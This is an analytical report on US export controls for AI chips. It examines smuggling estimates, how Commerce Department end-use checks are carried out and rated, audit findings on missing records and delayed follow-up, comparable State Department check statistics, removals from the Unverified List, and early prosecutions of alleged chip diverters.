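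Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 157,000 chips. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI allows for roughly that whole range of rates, with a median of 25 percent based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

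The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the first method.

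The published estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its dealer model on CNAS's, so any bad assumption CNAS made about dealers would have carried over into both. Some of the same cases also appear on both sides of Epoch AI's calculation.

Two alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and no court has confirmed the figure for either. Epoch AI partly allowed for this by counting anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Nvidia has since said it located substantially all of them. If so, the estimate should come down.

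Epoch AI also assumed that reports of smuggling are generally about 80 percent accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. Nobody has measured this, and even if the figure were right, it wouldn't apply to ordinary flagged shipments. Prosecutors and reporters usually drop their weakest leads before making an allegation public, so the flags that officials start with are probably wrong more often.

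## How an end-use check is carried out and rated

Trade records can show that servers reached Malaysia, but someone has to visit the data center to see whether they are still there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit of the Russia and Belarus checks lists five steps in a BIS end-use check: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Specialists choose the checks and write up the results, and export control officers, who are BIS special agents posted abroad, make most of the visits.

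### Arranging the visit

Once a supervisor has approved a target, the specialist asks the US exporter for documents on the sale, such as the invoice, the airway bill, photographs of the product, and any license and its conditions. BIS doesn't require the specialist to get these documents before the visit. Without them, an officer may arrive at a data center not knowing how many servers should be there, or which ones.

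The specialist also notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. So the buyer often knows an officer is coming. An honest company may need the notice to get its landlord's permission to enter the data hall and to find an employee who knows where each order went, but a dishonest company can use the time to borrow equipment to show the officer.

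BIS's target is 14 days from the request for pre-license checks and 60 days for post-shipment verifications, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The study covered firearms exports, which BIS also controls. BIS can't easily tell how often it meets these targets, because its case system doesn't record the date of the visit. GAO could measure only the time between the opening and closing of each record. The average was 159 days for pre-license checks and 91 days for post-shipment verifications, excluding the third of records that a supervisor had opened and closed on the same day. Those same-day records suggest that BIS sometimes entered a check only after finishing it.

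The 60-day deadline runs from the request, not from the delivery. Specialists often pick old transactions, so an officer could meet the deadline and still visit more than a year after the goods arrived.

### What the officer can establish on the day

An officer can collect photographs, emails and shipping documents during the visit. For AI servers, a thorough officer would ask to see the machines in their racks, compare their serial numbers with the exporter's records, and ask who pays to use them. Afterward the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating.

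BIS can check any party to a transaction, including the purchaser or a freight forwarder. GAO notes that a check on a freight forwarder might confirm that it passes goods on properly without establishing where they ended up. If an officer visits a Singapore freight company that handled a shipment of servers and finds its books in order, the servers could still be in Malaysia or China.

Even a visit to the right building covers one day, and usually one transaction. Suppose a company has bought 1,000 servers in five orders of 200, kept 200 and sent the other 800 to China. An officer checking any one order will find the right number of servers. Their serial numbers could show that they came from a different order, but would match if the officer happened to check the order the company had kept. The officer also can't know whether the servers will still be there next month.

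Honest companies can also do badly in an end-use check. The only manager who understands the purchase may be traveling, or a distributor may have lawfully resold the servers but be unable to find the contract. The officer then can't determine what happened to the goods, even though nothing illegal happened.

The result may also depend on who makes the visit. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Where no officer is available, BIS sends a *Sentinel team* of special agents from the US for about two weeks, or asks an American diplomat to go. The agents know export law but usually lack the diplomats' knowledge of the country. The diplomats generally have no experience of criminal investigation.

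Some of the diplomats belong to the Commerce Department's trade promotion service, whose job is to help American companies sell more. GAO found two cases in which one of these diplomats registered a foreign company as a delegate to a US gun show while completing the check on it. In at least two other cases, local embassy employees carried out a check by themselves, against BIS policy. These were all firearms checks. Such problems are less likely in Singapore or Taiwan, where BIS has its own officers.

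The officers' methods also vary. None of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with their predecessor to learn about the region. BIS's written procedures dated from 2016, and the officers either didn't know about them or didn't find them useful. One said every officer reports visits in a different format. Two officers who saw the same half-empty data hall could reasonably recommend different ratings.

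### The three ratings and what each requires

The specialist enters the results in the case system and proposes a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. After receiving an officer's results, the specialist has 10 days to submit a favorable check to the supervisor and five days to submit a check with either of the other two ratings, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This second audit, published in June, covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong.

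| Rating | What it means | What the specialist must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is using the item in full compliance with the license terms and US export regulations | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user or place | Add the party to BIS's internal watch list, and open an investigative lead if none exists |
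| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company didn't cooperate, the officer couldn't find it or enter the site, or nobody could establish what had happened to the item | Add the party to the watch list, and consider nominating it to the public Unverified List |

An unfavorable rating is not a finding of diversion. A company that breached a license condition by moving its servers to another of its own buildings could get the same rating as one that sent them to Shenzhen.

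A favorable rating can also mean less than the definition suggests. GAO describes it as a finding that the party is a reliable recipient of US goods, which gives little information about where a particular item is. For a freight forwarder, the rating can only sensibly mean this, because a forwarder doesn't use the goods.

An *investigative lead* is a preliminary inquiry into whether somebody broke the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. Of the 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus that it opened during the May audit period, it had closed only seven. An unfavorable rating can therefore leave a company under suspicion for years, even if BIS follows its procedure.

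BIS uses the *watch list* to flag parties for extra screening when they appear in a license application. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company on the list could keep buying AI servers, because it usually needed no license and the seller couldn't see the list. BIS also uses the list to pick targets for future checks, but a specialist would still have to spot the next shipment.

The Unverified List is public, so it warns sellers directly. For buyers of this kind, nomination to that list could matter more than the watch list. The auditors' outline of the process presents nomination as the normal step after an unverified check, but they later explain that BIS guidance recommends it only in certain circumstances.

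### Missing records and missing follow-up

The auditors examined 157 checks for the May audit. They took all 38 unfavorable and all 94 unverified checks in the Russia and Belarus group but only 25 favorable ones, so their results are a better guide to how BIS handles failed checks than to how it handles checks in general.

The case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent. When the auditors asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, and some specialists had been keeping papers outside the system. They couldn't find anything for seven checks, not even the officer's trip report.

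Supervisors rely on the trip report to decide the rating, and specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping documents when they submitted a check. If an officer reports seeing 40 servers but an invoice in the specialist's files lists 60, a supervisor who reads only the report may approve a favorable rating for a company that has diverted 20 servers. Lost records can also hurt an honest company. If BIS rated a company unverified because it couldn't account for 20 servers, and the company finds the resale contract a year later, BIS may no longer have the records to check the contract against.

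Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. BIS officials agreed that the specialists should have created a lead for each, and blamed a lack of oversight or said that staff had taken other action instead. Without a lead, a smuggler could escape investigation. An innocent company could also stay on the watch list while nobody works on its case, since an investigation is BIS's best chance of finding the innocent explanation.

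BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the watch list within days of the check closing. The auditors counted what happened after the 94 unverified checks:

| When the party went on the watch list | Checks |
|---|---|
| On time | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| After more than a year | 23 |
| Not at all | 15 |

The longest delay was 706 days. Specialists added 19 parties to the list only after the auditors asked whether they were on it. BIS attributed the delays to the heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia and Belarus.

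For those 706 days, a shell buyer could have applied for licenses without the extra screening. A late entry can also be unfair to the company. An officer might have visited a company's old address in 2022 and found nobody there. Even if the company has traded openly from its new office ever since, a specialist who makes the overdue entry in 2024 will still base it on the failed visit.

Few parties whose checks were rated unverified reached the Unverified List. BIS added none after the 29 unverified checks in fiscal year 2022 and eight after the 65 in fiscal year 2023. Specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated parties in 19 more cases. In one, a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, so a seller checking the public list would not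 have found it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

The auditors call parties with unverified checks potential violators, and in places simply violators. That goes too far, because an unverified rating shows only that BIS couldn't complete the check. By contrast, Kamlager-Dove (2026), a member of Congress from California, warns in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to put parties on watch lists wrongly. The amendment gives no examples, and neither audit counts innocent companies on the watch list, so we don't know how common this is.

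### Checks that stayed open or never happened

The June audit covers 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. When the auditors looked, 99 (about 15 percent) were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. BIS had the types of goods redacted from the public version, so it is unclear whether they included AI chips.

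In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not finished rating the check and sending it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In five cases specialists had failed to open a lead, and in 13 they had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to the watch list. Until BIS fixed this in response to the audit, an officer could have found clear signs of diversion without any effect on the company's next license application. A company that had passed its inspection would also have had no favorable rating.

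BIS responded oddly to the 23 visits it didn't make. It put internal notices in its system so that the Chinese companies would get extra scrutiny before receiving more US goods. The companies came under this additional suspicion because BIS didn't send anyone, not because they had refused or failed a visit. The notices may still be sensible, since BIS had originally picked these shipments because something about them worried a specialist.

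BIS management learned about the 99 open checks from the auditors. The case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to look through the records one at a time. The same audit office had reported in 2020 that some checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating.

In its reply to the June audit, BIS objected to the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls on China. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. But it accepted both recommendations and promised that its head of enforcement would get regular updates on verification outcomes. After the May audit, it had also agreed to revise its procedures and training and to program the case system so that supervisors confirm the follow-up.

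That programming may not solve the problem of overdue checks. BIS told the June auditors that it had no plans to add automatic alerts to the old system and would replace its technology instead. According to GAO, BIS began phasing in a new system in October 2024, but finishing it depends on funding.

### How many officers BIS has

In its defense, BIS also told the auditors that the number of officers and the money for travel limit how many checks it can do. During the May audit period, its 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad had help from only two special agents in the US, who traveled as a Sentinel team. BIS had set up three of its ten overseas posts only in 2022.

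If 11 officers did 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, each averaged about 147, or nearly three a week. They also organize events for foreign companies and work with host governments, and the four GAO interviewed described these duties as primary parts of the job. With this workload, an officer has little time to match hundreds of serial numbers or revisit a site.

The current number of export control officers is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists 11 officer positions: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. It also lists an analyst in Ottawa. But in July the BIS head, Kessler, asked Congress for money to raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*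 takes the 25 to be export control officers, which would mean their number has more than doubled.

The list of posts may be out of date, or the 25 may include other staff or jobs BIS hasn't yet filled. Unfilled jobs are a plausible explanation because Congress had recently provided money specifically for hiring export control officers. In February, BIS's head of enforcement described hiring as a priority and resources as still thin (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

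It is hard to say how many officers would be enough. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for determining its staffing needs. Kamlager-Dove's amendment would require at least 30 officers, and Kessler wants 65 overseas officials. The budget request would also expand BIS's enforcement unit as a whole from 299 positions to 669. More officers would help with the visits, but they wouldn't fix the delays in the specialists' work.

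The new license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia will probably increase the need for pre-license checks, which BIS has rarely done. Sentinel teams typically can't do them, because they plan their trips weeks ahead and the deadline is 14 days. Most of the new checks would therefore fall to the Singapore post, which has one officer on BIS's list.

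## How often checked shipments and listed companies prove benign

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells Congress each year how many end-use checks it completed, but its report for fiscal year 2025 omits the results. The best published results come from an audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus. The State Department also reports on a similar program for weapons, and the rules that remove companies from the Unverified List show what later happened to some buyers that BIS had been unable to verify. None of these sources separates AI chips from other goods.

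### Results of the Russia and Belarus checks

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit counted 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already refusing licenses to send high-risk goods to those two countries, so its specialists looked mostly at shipments to other places that might be forwarded to Russia or Belarus. AI chips shipped through Singapore or Malaysia pose the same problem.

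| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

Of the 676 checks, 544 were favorable, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were unverified. If all the unverified parties were innocent, 38 checks (5.6 percent) involved a violation. If none of them was, 132 did (19.5 percent). The innocent share is therefore between 80.5 and 94.4 percent, assuming that the officers were right about every favorable check and that every unfavorable one involved a real violation.

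Excluding the unverified cases, the violation rate is 6.5 percent (38 of 582). That rate applies to all cases only if the unverified ones resemble the rest, which is doubtful.

The lower bound for diversion alone is below 5.6 percent, because an officer can also rate a check unfavorable when the buyer broke a license condition. The audit doesn't divide the 38 cases by type of violation. Nearly all of BIS's investigations related to Russia and Belarus were still open.

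Between the two years, the combined share of unfavorable and unverified checks rose only from 17.8 to 20.1 percent, but the unfavorable share alone rose from 1.1 to 7.2 percent while the unverified share fell. More smuggling could explain the rise in unfavorable checks, and so could specialists getting better at choosing which transactions to check. Timing probably contributed too. The strict controls began in February 2022, and some specialists picked transactions at least a year old, so many of the shipments they checked in fiscal year 2022 would have left before the new rules existed.

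BIS and the auditors described the total of almost 20 percent differently. BIS told the auditors that this share of the checks was "non-favorable", meaning unfavorable or unverified. In summarizing the letter, the auditors wrote that nearly 20 percent had "resulted in unfavorable outcomes". A reader who applied the official definitions to that summary would think that officers had found signs of a violation in one check out of five, when they had found them in one out of 18.

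BIS used the combined figure to argue that its checks are effective. But officers couldn't complete 94 of those 132 checks, or 71 percent. An incomplete check gives BIS reason to be careful with the buyer next time, but it is weak evidence that the specialist had picked a smuggler.

### The State Department's checks on arms exports

The State Department runs its own end-use checks, called Blue Lantern, on exports of weapons and other defense goods. Its staff check foreign buyers before licensing, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Of the more than 350 cases closed in fiscal year 2025, 27 percent (about 95) were unfavorable, according to a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that 123 of 341 cases, or 36 percent, were unfavorable the year before.

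These rates are more comparable to BIS's combined 19.5 percent than to the 5.6 percent in the Russia and Belarus checks. The State Department counts refused and incomplete checks as unfavorable, while BIS would rate most of them unverified.

The reasons for the unfavorable findings show how few of them concern goods that went astray.

| Leading cause of an unfavorable finding | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
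| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of the goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| Existence of the foreign party not confirmed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Unlicensed party involved | 22 | Not among the causes given |
| Unauthorized reexport or retransfer | 4 | Not among the causes given |

The 2025 causes add up to 118, more than the roughly 95 unfavorable cases, so the department must have recorded more than one cause for some of them. Even so, the foreign party refused to cooperate in well over half of the unfavorable cases, compared with about a quarter in 2024. The number of refusals rose even though the headline rate improved.

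A buyer may refuse an end-use check to hide smuggling, because it lost interest in the purchase while waiting for the license, or because it works for a defense ministry that keeps foreign officials out of its buildings. The published totals don't separate these reasons.

Derogatory information means that officials know something bad about the party, but it may have nothing to do with the shipment. Poor storage is a reason to worry about theft. Only one cause in the table, unauthorized reexport or retransfer, clearly describes goods going to someone who shouldn't have them. It accounted for four cases in 2024, or 1.2 percent of all cases closed that year.

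The figures for fiscal year 2022 are similar. The State Department closed 226 checks and rated 67 of them, or 30 percent, unfavorable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. It documented three unauthorized reexports or retransfers but no actual or potential diversion. The department evidently defines diversion narrowly. If diversion includes any move to a user or place that the license doesn't permit, those three cases would count, and the confirmed diversion rate would be 1.3 percent. Officials referred seven of the unfavorable checks to the office that handles compliance cases.

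Confirmed cases may be rare partly because pre-license checks happen before anything ships, so they can't find diverted goods. If a check stops a shell buyer from getting a license, the diversion it prevented never appears in the statistics. The 1.2 percent for 2024 is therefore a minimum, and the true share of bad buyers could be anywhere from there to the full 36 percent, or higher if some favorable findings were wrong.

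#### Rates for one product or region don't carry over to another

The Blue Lantern figures also suggest that the Russia and Belarus percentages shouldn't be applied to AI chips, because results can vary widely with the type of goods checked. In fiscal year 2022, the same department ran all 226 Blue Lantern checks. Three of the 36 checks involving firearms were unfavorable (8 percent), compared with 34 percent of the other 190.

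Regional rates vary even more, often because there are so few checks. The unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. The department started only about six checks there in 2024, so 16.7 percent probably means one unfavorable result out of six. If BIS publishes results for AI chip buyers in a country such as Thailand, readers will need the number of checks as well as the percentage.

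#### Flags that officials dismiss without a visit

Blue Lantern also provides rare data on flags that never lead to a check. The State Department compares the names on license applications with a watch list of about 295,000 parties. In fiscal year 2025 it reviewed 173,514 matches and started just over 390 checks. Even if every check had begun with a match, officials would have handled more than 99 percent of the matches without one.

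Many matches were presumably coincidences of name, or repeat applications from a company the staff already knew. Officials may also have refused some licenses without checking the buyer. If we counted every name match as a flag, the share that proved innocent would probably be much higher than the 73 percent of completed cases that ended favorably. But nobody has published how the matches turned out, and a match that an official dismisses without an inspection is less certain to be innocent than a buyer that passes one.

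### How companies leave the Unverified List

A BIS rating describes a single check. The Unverified List shows what happened to some companies afterward, because BIS must publish a rule whenever it adds or removes a company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) explains that a company can end up on the Unverified List because officials can't find it or it can't account for the goods, but also because its government ignores, refuses or delays requests for a visit.

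Listing a company makes trade with it harder but does not forbid it. Sellers can no longer use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without an individual license. When a shipment needs no license at all, the seller must first get a signed statement from the listed buyer. To get off the list, the company must show that it is genuine and reliable, which in practice means passing a check.

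BIS published four rounds of removals in 2022 and 2023:

| Round of removals | Removed after BIS verified the company | Moved to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 9 | 0 |
| December 2022 | 27 | 10 |
| August 2023 | 33 | 2 |
| December 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 73 | 12 |

Of the 85 parties that left the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had verified 73, or 86 percent. The October figure comes from a BIS rule (2022), and the 2023 figures come from its summaries in *Published 2023* (2023).

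The figures show that a failed check often has an innocent explanation, since BIS could not vouch for these 73 parties at first and later could. But the share of listed companies that are innocent can't be assumed to be 86 percent, because that calculation leaves out companies that stay on the list, such as shell buyers that can't pass an inspection because they have no office. BIS also added 109 parties in the same two years, but we can't subtract the removals from the additions to get a rate, because some of the companies that left may have joined before 2022.

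#### The twelve that moved to the Entity List

The 12 moves to the stricter Entity List are not 12 confirmed diversions. BIS moved nine Russian parties in December 2022 because their government had prevented checks for 60 days or more. It cited an unacceptable risk of diversion but didn't say that any of them had diverted anything. Two more Russian parties left the Unverified List in 2023 after BIS had put them on the Entity List.

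The remaining party was Chinese, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) says it moved that party for reasons unrelated to a blocked check. BIS may have had evidence of wrongdoing in this case, but the Entity List requires much less proof than a criminal court would. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has been involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

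BIS concluded that 73 parties were genuine, and we don't know of any among the 12 whose failed check led to a proven case of diversion.

#### Why so many companies passed at once

BIS verified 69 of the 73 parties in the three rounds between October 2022 and August 2023, and 66 of the 73 were Chinese. In October 2022, BIS announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if the company's government kept blocking checks, which gave Beijing a strong reason to allow them. The timing suggests that lack of access had been the main obstacle to verification.

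Figures from the June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General fit this explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the next year. China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions around then, so the threat of the Entity List may not fully explain the increase. When BIS announced the August 2023 removals, it quoted Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, presenting them as the benefit that companies receive "when they or a host government cooperates".

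Eight of the 26 Chinese parties that BIS removed from the Unverified List in December 2022 were universities, university departments or research institutes, including ShanghaiTech University and the Institute of Chemistry of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. University campuses are easy to find, so these checks had probably failed because nobody arranged the visit or because the paperwork was incomplete.

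An unverified AI chip buyer in Southeast Asia may be less likely to later prove genuine than the Chinese removals suggest. If a company in Malaysia or Singapore can't be verified, a blocked visit is a less likely reason than it was in China before late 2022. BIS has an officer in Singapore, and officials there have been investigating some of the same buyers. The published rules contain too few unverified companies from the region to test whether fewer of them prove genuine. The August 2023 round included one party each in Singapore, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Five months earlier, BIS had added 32 parties in 11 countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 32 Entities and Persons to Unverified List* (2023).

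BIS has used the Unverified List less since then, publishing only one rule on it in fiscal year 2025. That rule added 18 parties and removed five, three in China and two in the United Arab Emirates (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025)). With so few changes, the list is now a poor guide to the results of end-use checks.

#### One company's eight months on the list

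WuXi Biologics develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. In February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put two of its subsidiaries, one in the city of Wuxi and one in Shanghai, on the Unverified List (BioPharma-Reporter, *US adds WuXi Biologics subsidiaries to 'unverified list' of exporters*, 2022). They were among 33 Chinese parties added that day. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives the same reason for all 33, that BIS couldn't complete a check satisfactorily "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control".

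WuXi Biologics blamed the listing on delays in the checks it needed to receive certain US products. Commerce Department officials completed an on-site check of its Wuxi subsidiary in June, according to a company statement (WuXi Biologics, 2022). BIS took the subsidiary off the list on October 7.

Caixin's *U.S. Removes Chinese Biotech Subsidiary From 'Unverified List'* (2022) reported in October that the company's Shanghai subsidiary would remain on the list for the foreseeable future. BIS later verified that subsidiary too, and removed it on December 16.

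BIS had doubts about the Wuxi subsidiary for eight months and the Shanghai subsidiary for ten, and both subsidiaries turned out to be genuine. In July 2022, the Wuxi subsidiary was still on the list, although it had already passed its inspection. A count of outcomes that November would have shown one innocent company and one unresolved case.

BIS wrote in the December 2022 rule that it could still take action later against the companies it was removing from the list, including putting them on the Entity List. Verification means officials believe a company is legitimate and reliable, but they may not have traced every US product it ever bought.

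### How few exports get a check

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. That is about 23 percent above the yearly average for 2022 and 2023, but still tiny compared with the number of shipments. For China and Hong Kong, the June audit gives figures for each year:

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports for each verification |
|---|---|---|---|
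| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | about 10,300 |

In 2024, BIS selected about 0.01 percent of exports for end-use checks. The auditors describe the coverage as "less than 1 percent", which is correct but could suggest a share a hundred times larger.

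The share of sensitive goods that gets checked must be higher than this and would be more useful to know, but we can't calculate it because nobody has published the number of controlled shipments. The verification column is also slightly inflated, because it includes the 23 approved checks that officers never carried out.

These figures miss the most important shipments of smuggled AI chips because the totals come from US export records for goods declared as going to China or Hong Kong. A server smuggled to Shenzhen through Malaysia would appear in US records as an export to Malaysia, if at all. Many AI servers leave from factories in Taiwan, and US customs never records them as exports.

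Low coverage doesn't by itself mean that most smuggling goes unnoticed. One visit to a large data center can account for thousands of chips. BIS could in principle inspect the few dozen biggest buyers in Southeast Asia every year, but whether it does is unknown.

### No published results for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never said how many of the 1,840 checks concerned AI chips, or what those checks found. Its annual report describes the Super Micro indictment as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, but doesn't break down the checks by product. The May audit covers Russia and Belarus, and the June audit covers the relevant country but has no table of ratings.

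In 2025 Congress amended the main export control law to require annual reports on end-use checks and license applications involving certain listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The reports go to one House committee and one Senate committee.

The reporting requirement is too narrow to show how often suspected AI chip diversion proves innocent. According to a version of the same article on Mondaq, the requirement covers only parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a BIS list of companies with military customers or uses, and only in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A new cloud company in Malaysia is on neither list, and Malaysia is not under such an embargo. Smugglers use shell buyers because those companies don't appear on any list, so a complete report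 to Congress could still omit them.

The mandatory report would also leave out the results of checks under the new license requirement for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, unless the buyer was a listed party in an embargoed country. BIS could publish these results voluntarily. A table with the number of AI chip checks in each country and the three ratings would reveal very little about any one investigation, though BIS might worry that it would show smugglers where officers rarely go.

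### Detentions and seizures

BIS counted 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, but these totals don't show what share of detained shipments were cleared, because BIS doesn't report the outcome of each detention. If agents detained a shipment in September 2025 and seized it in November, the detention would count toward fiscal year 2025 and the seizure toward fiscal year 2026. Agents may also seize goods they never formally detained, for example during a search.

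The release of a detained shipment doesn't always mean the exporter did nothing wrong. The exporter may have corrected a false description or applied for a license it should already have had. In such cases the goods weren't diverted, but the agents were right to stop them.

BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year. It generally sends one when it believes someone broke the rules but decides not to seek a penalty. These companies shouldn't be counted as innocent, though no court or settlement has established that they did anything wrong.

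The criminal statistics also can't be used to work out how often technology goes to the wrong buyer, let alone how often AI chips do. The annual report credits BIS investigations with the convictions of 65 people and companies, but these include people who sent firearms to Mexico, a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-car operation, and another whose case involved drones for drug smugglers.

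### A favorable check isn't always a false lead

In the Russia and Belarus figures, which are the most complete, four out of five checks ended favorably. But BIS hadn't necessarily suspected all of those companies, so even these figures don't show how often a suspicion is wrong.

Specialists choose many checks based on BIS's yearly strategy, which gives priority to certain goods and regions. For the 23 checks in China and Hong Kong that officers never made, the auditors say the goods may have been of concern for reasons related to national security, weapons of mass destruction, military end users or "investigative concerns". Only the last necessarily involves doubts about a particular transaction or company. An officer might visit a respected hospital simply because it had bought a sensitive laboratory instrument. If everything is in order, the visit confirms what BIS expected and does not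 count as a false lead.

The share of suspicions that proved unfounded depends heavily on how many checks were routine. Suppose that half of the 676 checks were routine and that 95 percent of those ended favorably. That accounts for 321 favorable results and leaves 223 for the 338 checks that started with a suspicion, or 66 percent. If three-quarters of the checks were routine, the same calculation leaves 62 favorable results for 169 suspicious cases, or 37 percent. Most suspicions would then be unfounded in the first case but either justified or unresolved in the second. These proportions are invented for illustration, but both scenarios are compatible with the published totals.

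The checks aren't a random sample of shipments, because specialists choose which ones to check. If they are good at spotting risky shipments, diversion is more common among the ones they choose than among exports in general, so the range of 5.6 to 19.5 percent would be too high for an average shipment. The sample also depends on access, since officers can inspect a buyer only where the host government allows it and BIS can afford to send someone. A country that refuses all visits will produce a few unverified ratings and then perhaps no checks, because specialists have little reason to keep requesting them.

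BIS may already have some of the information it needs to separate routine checks from those that began with a red flag. One of its internal guides is titled *Reasons for Opening End-Use Checks in IMS-R*, which suggests that specialists enter a reason in IMS-R, the BIS case system, when they open a check. If they do, BIS could sort the ratings by reason and compare the two groups. The comparison would be rough, since the auditors found in 2020 that some of the data in the system was inaccurate. It would also depend on specialists having used the categories consistently, and they have rarely been consistent in other parts of their work.

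## What turned suspicion into charges in the AI chip cases

Published results of end-use checks give totals but almost no detail about individual buyers. Court papers cover only a handful of AI chip cases, but they describe them closely, down to the labels on the boxes. They also show how much evidence investigators needed beyond the shipping records before they could charge anyone.

Most of these papers contain only the prosecution's account. A *criminal complaint* rests on an agent's sworn statement, and an *indictment* is a charge that a grand jury has approved. Both require probable cause, a much lower standard than the one for conviction. Of the six AI chip cases described in detail below, only the Texas case has publicly known guilty pleas.

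### ALX Solutions and EarthMade: the source of the money

In August 2025, US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company opened shortly after the first chip controls took effect in October 2022. Investigators reviewed its export records and found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that ALX was really sending GPUs to China, in a scheme worth tens of millions of dollars. The chips included Nvidia H100s, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

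The route could have been lawful, because most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could receive these chips without a US license, and freight companies routinely handle other people's goods.

The bank records were more revealing. The companies that supposedly received the goods had paid ALX nothing, while companies in Hong Kong and China had sent it numerous payments, including $1 million in January 2024. The missing payments prove little by themselves, because a freight company doesn't normally pay for the goods it carries. But ALX never applied for a license, and from late 2023 it needed one wherever the chips were going if the real buyer had its headquarters in China.

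Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labeled a December 2024 shipment of GPUs. Agents then searched the company's office, seized both defendants' phones, and reported finding messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to get around US law. If the messages are as clear as prosecutors describe, they remove most of the remaining doubt. The court scheduled an arraignment for September 11, 2025, and no later plea or verdict appears to be public.

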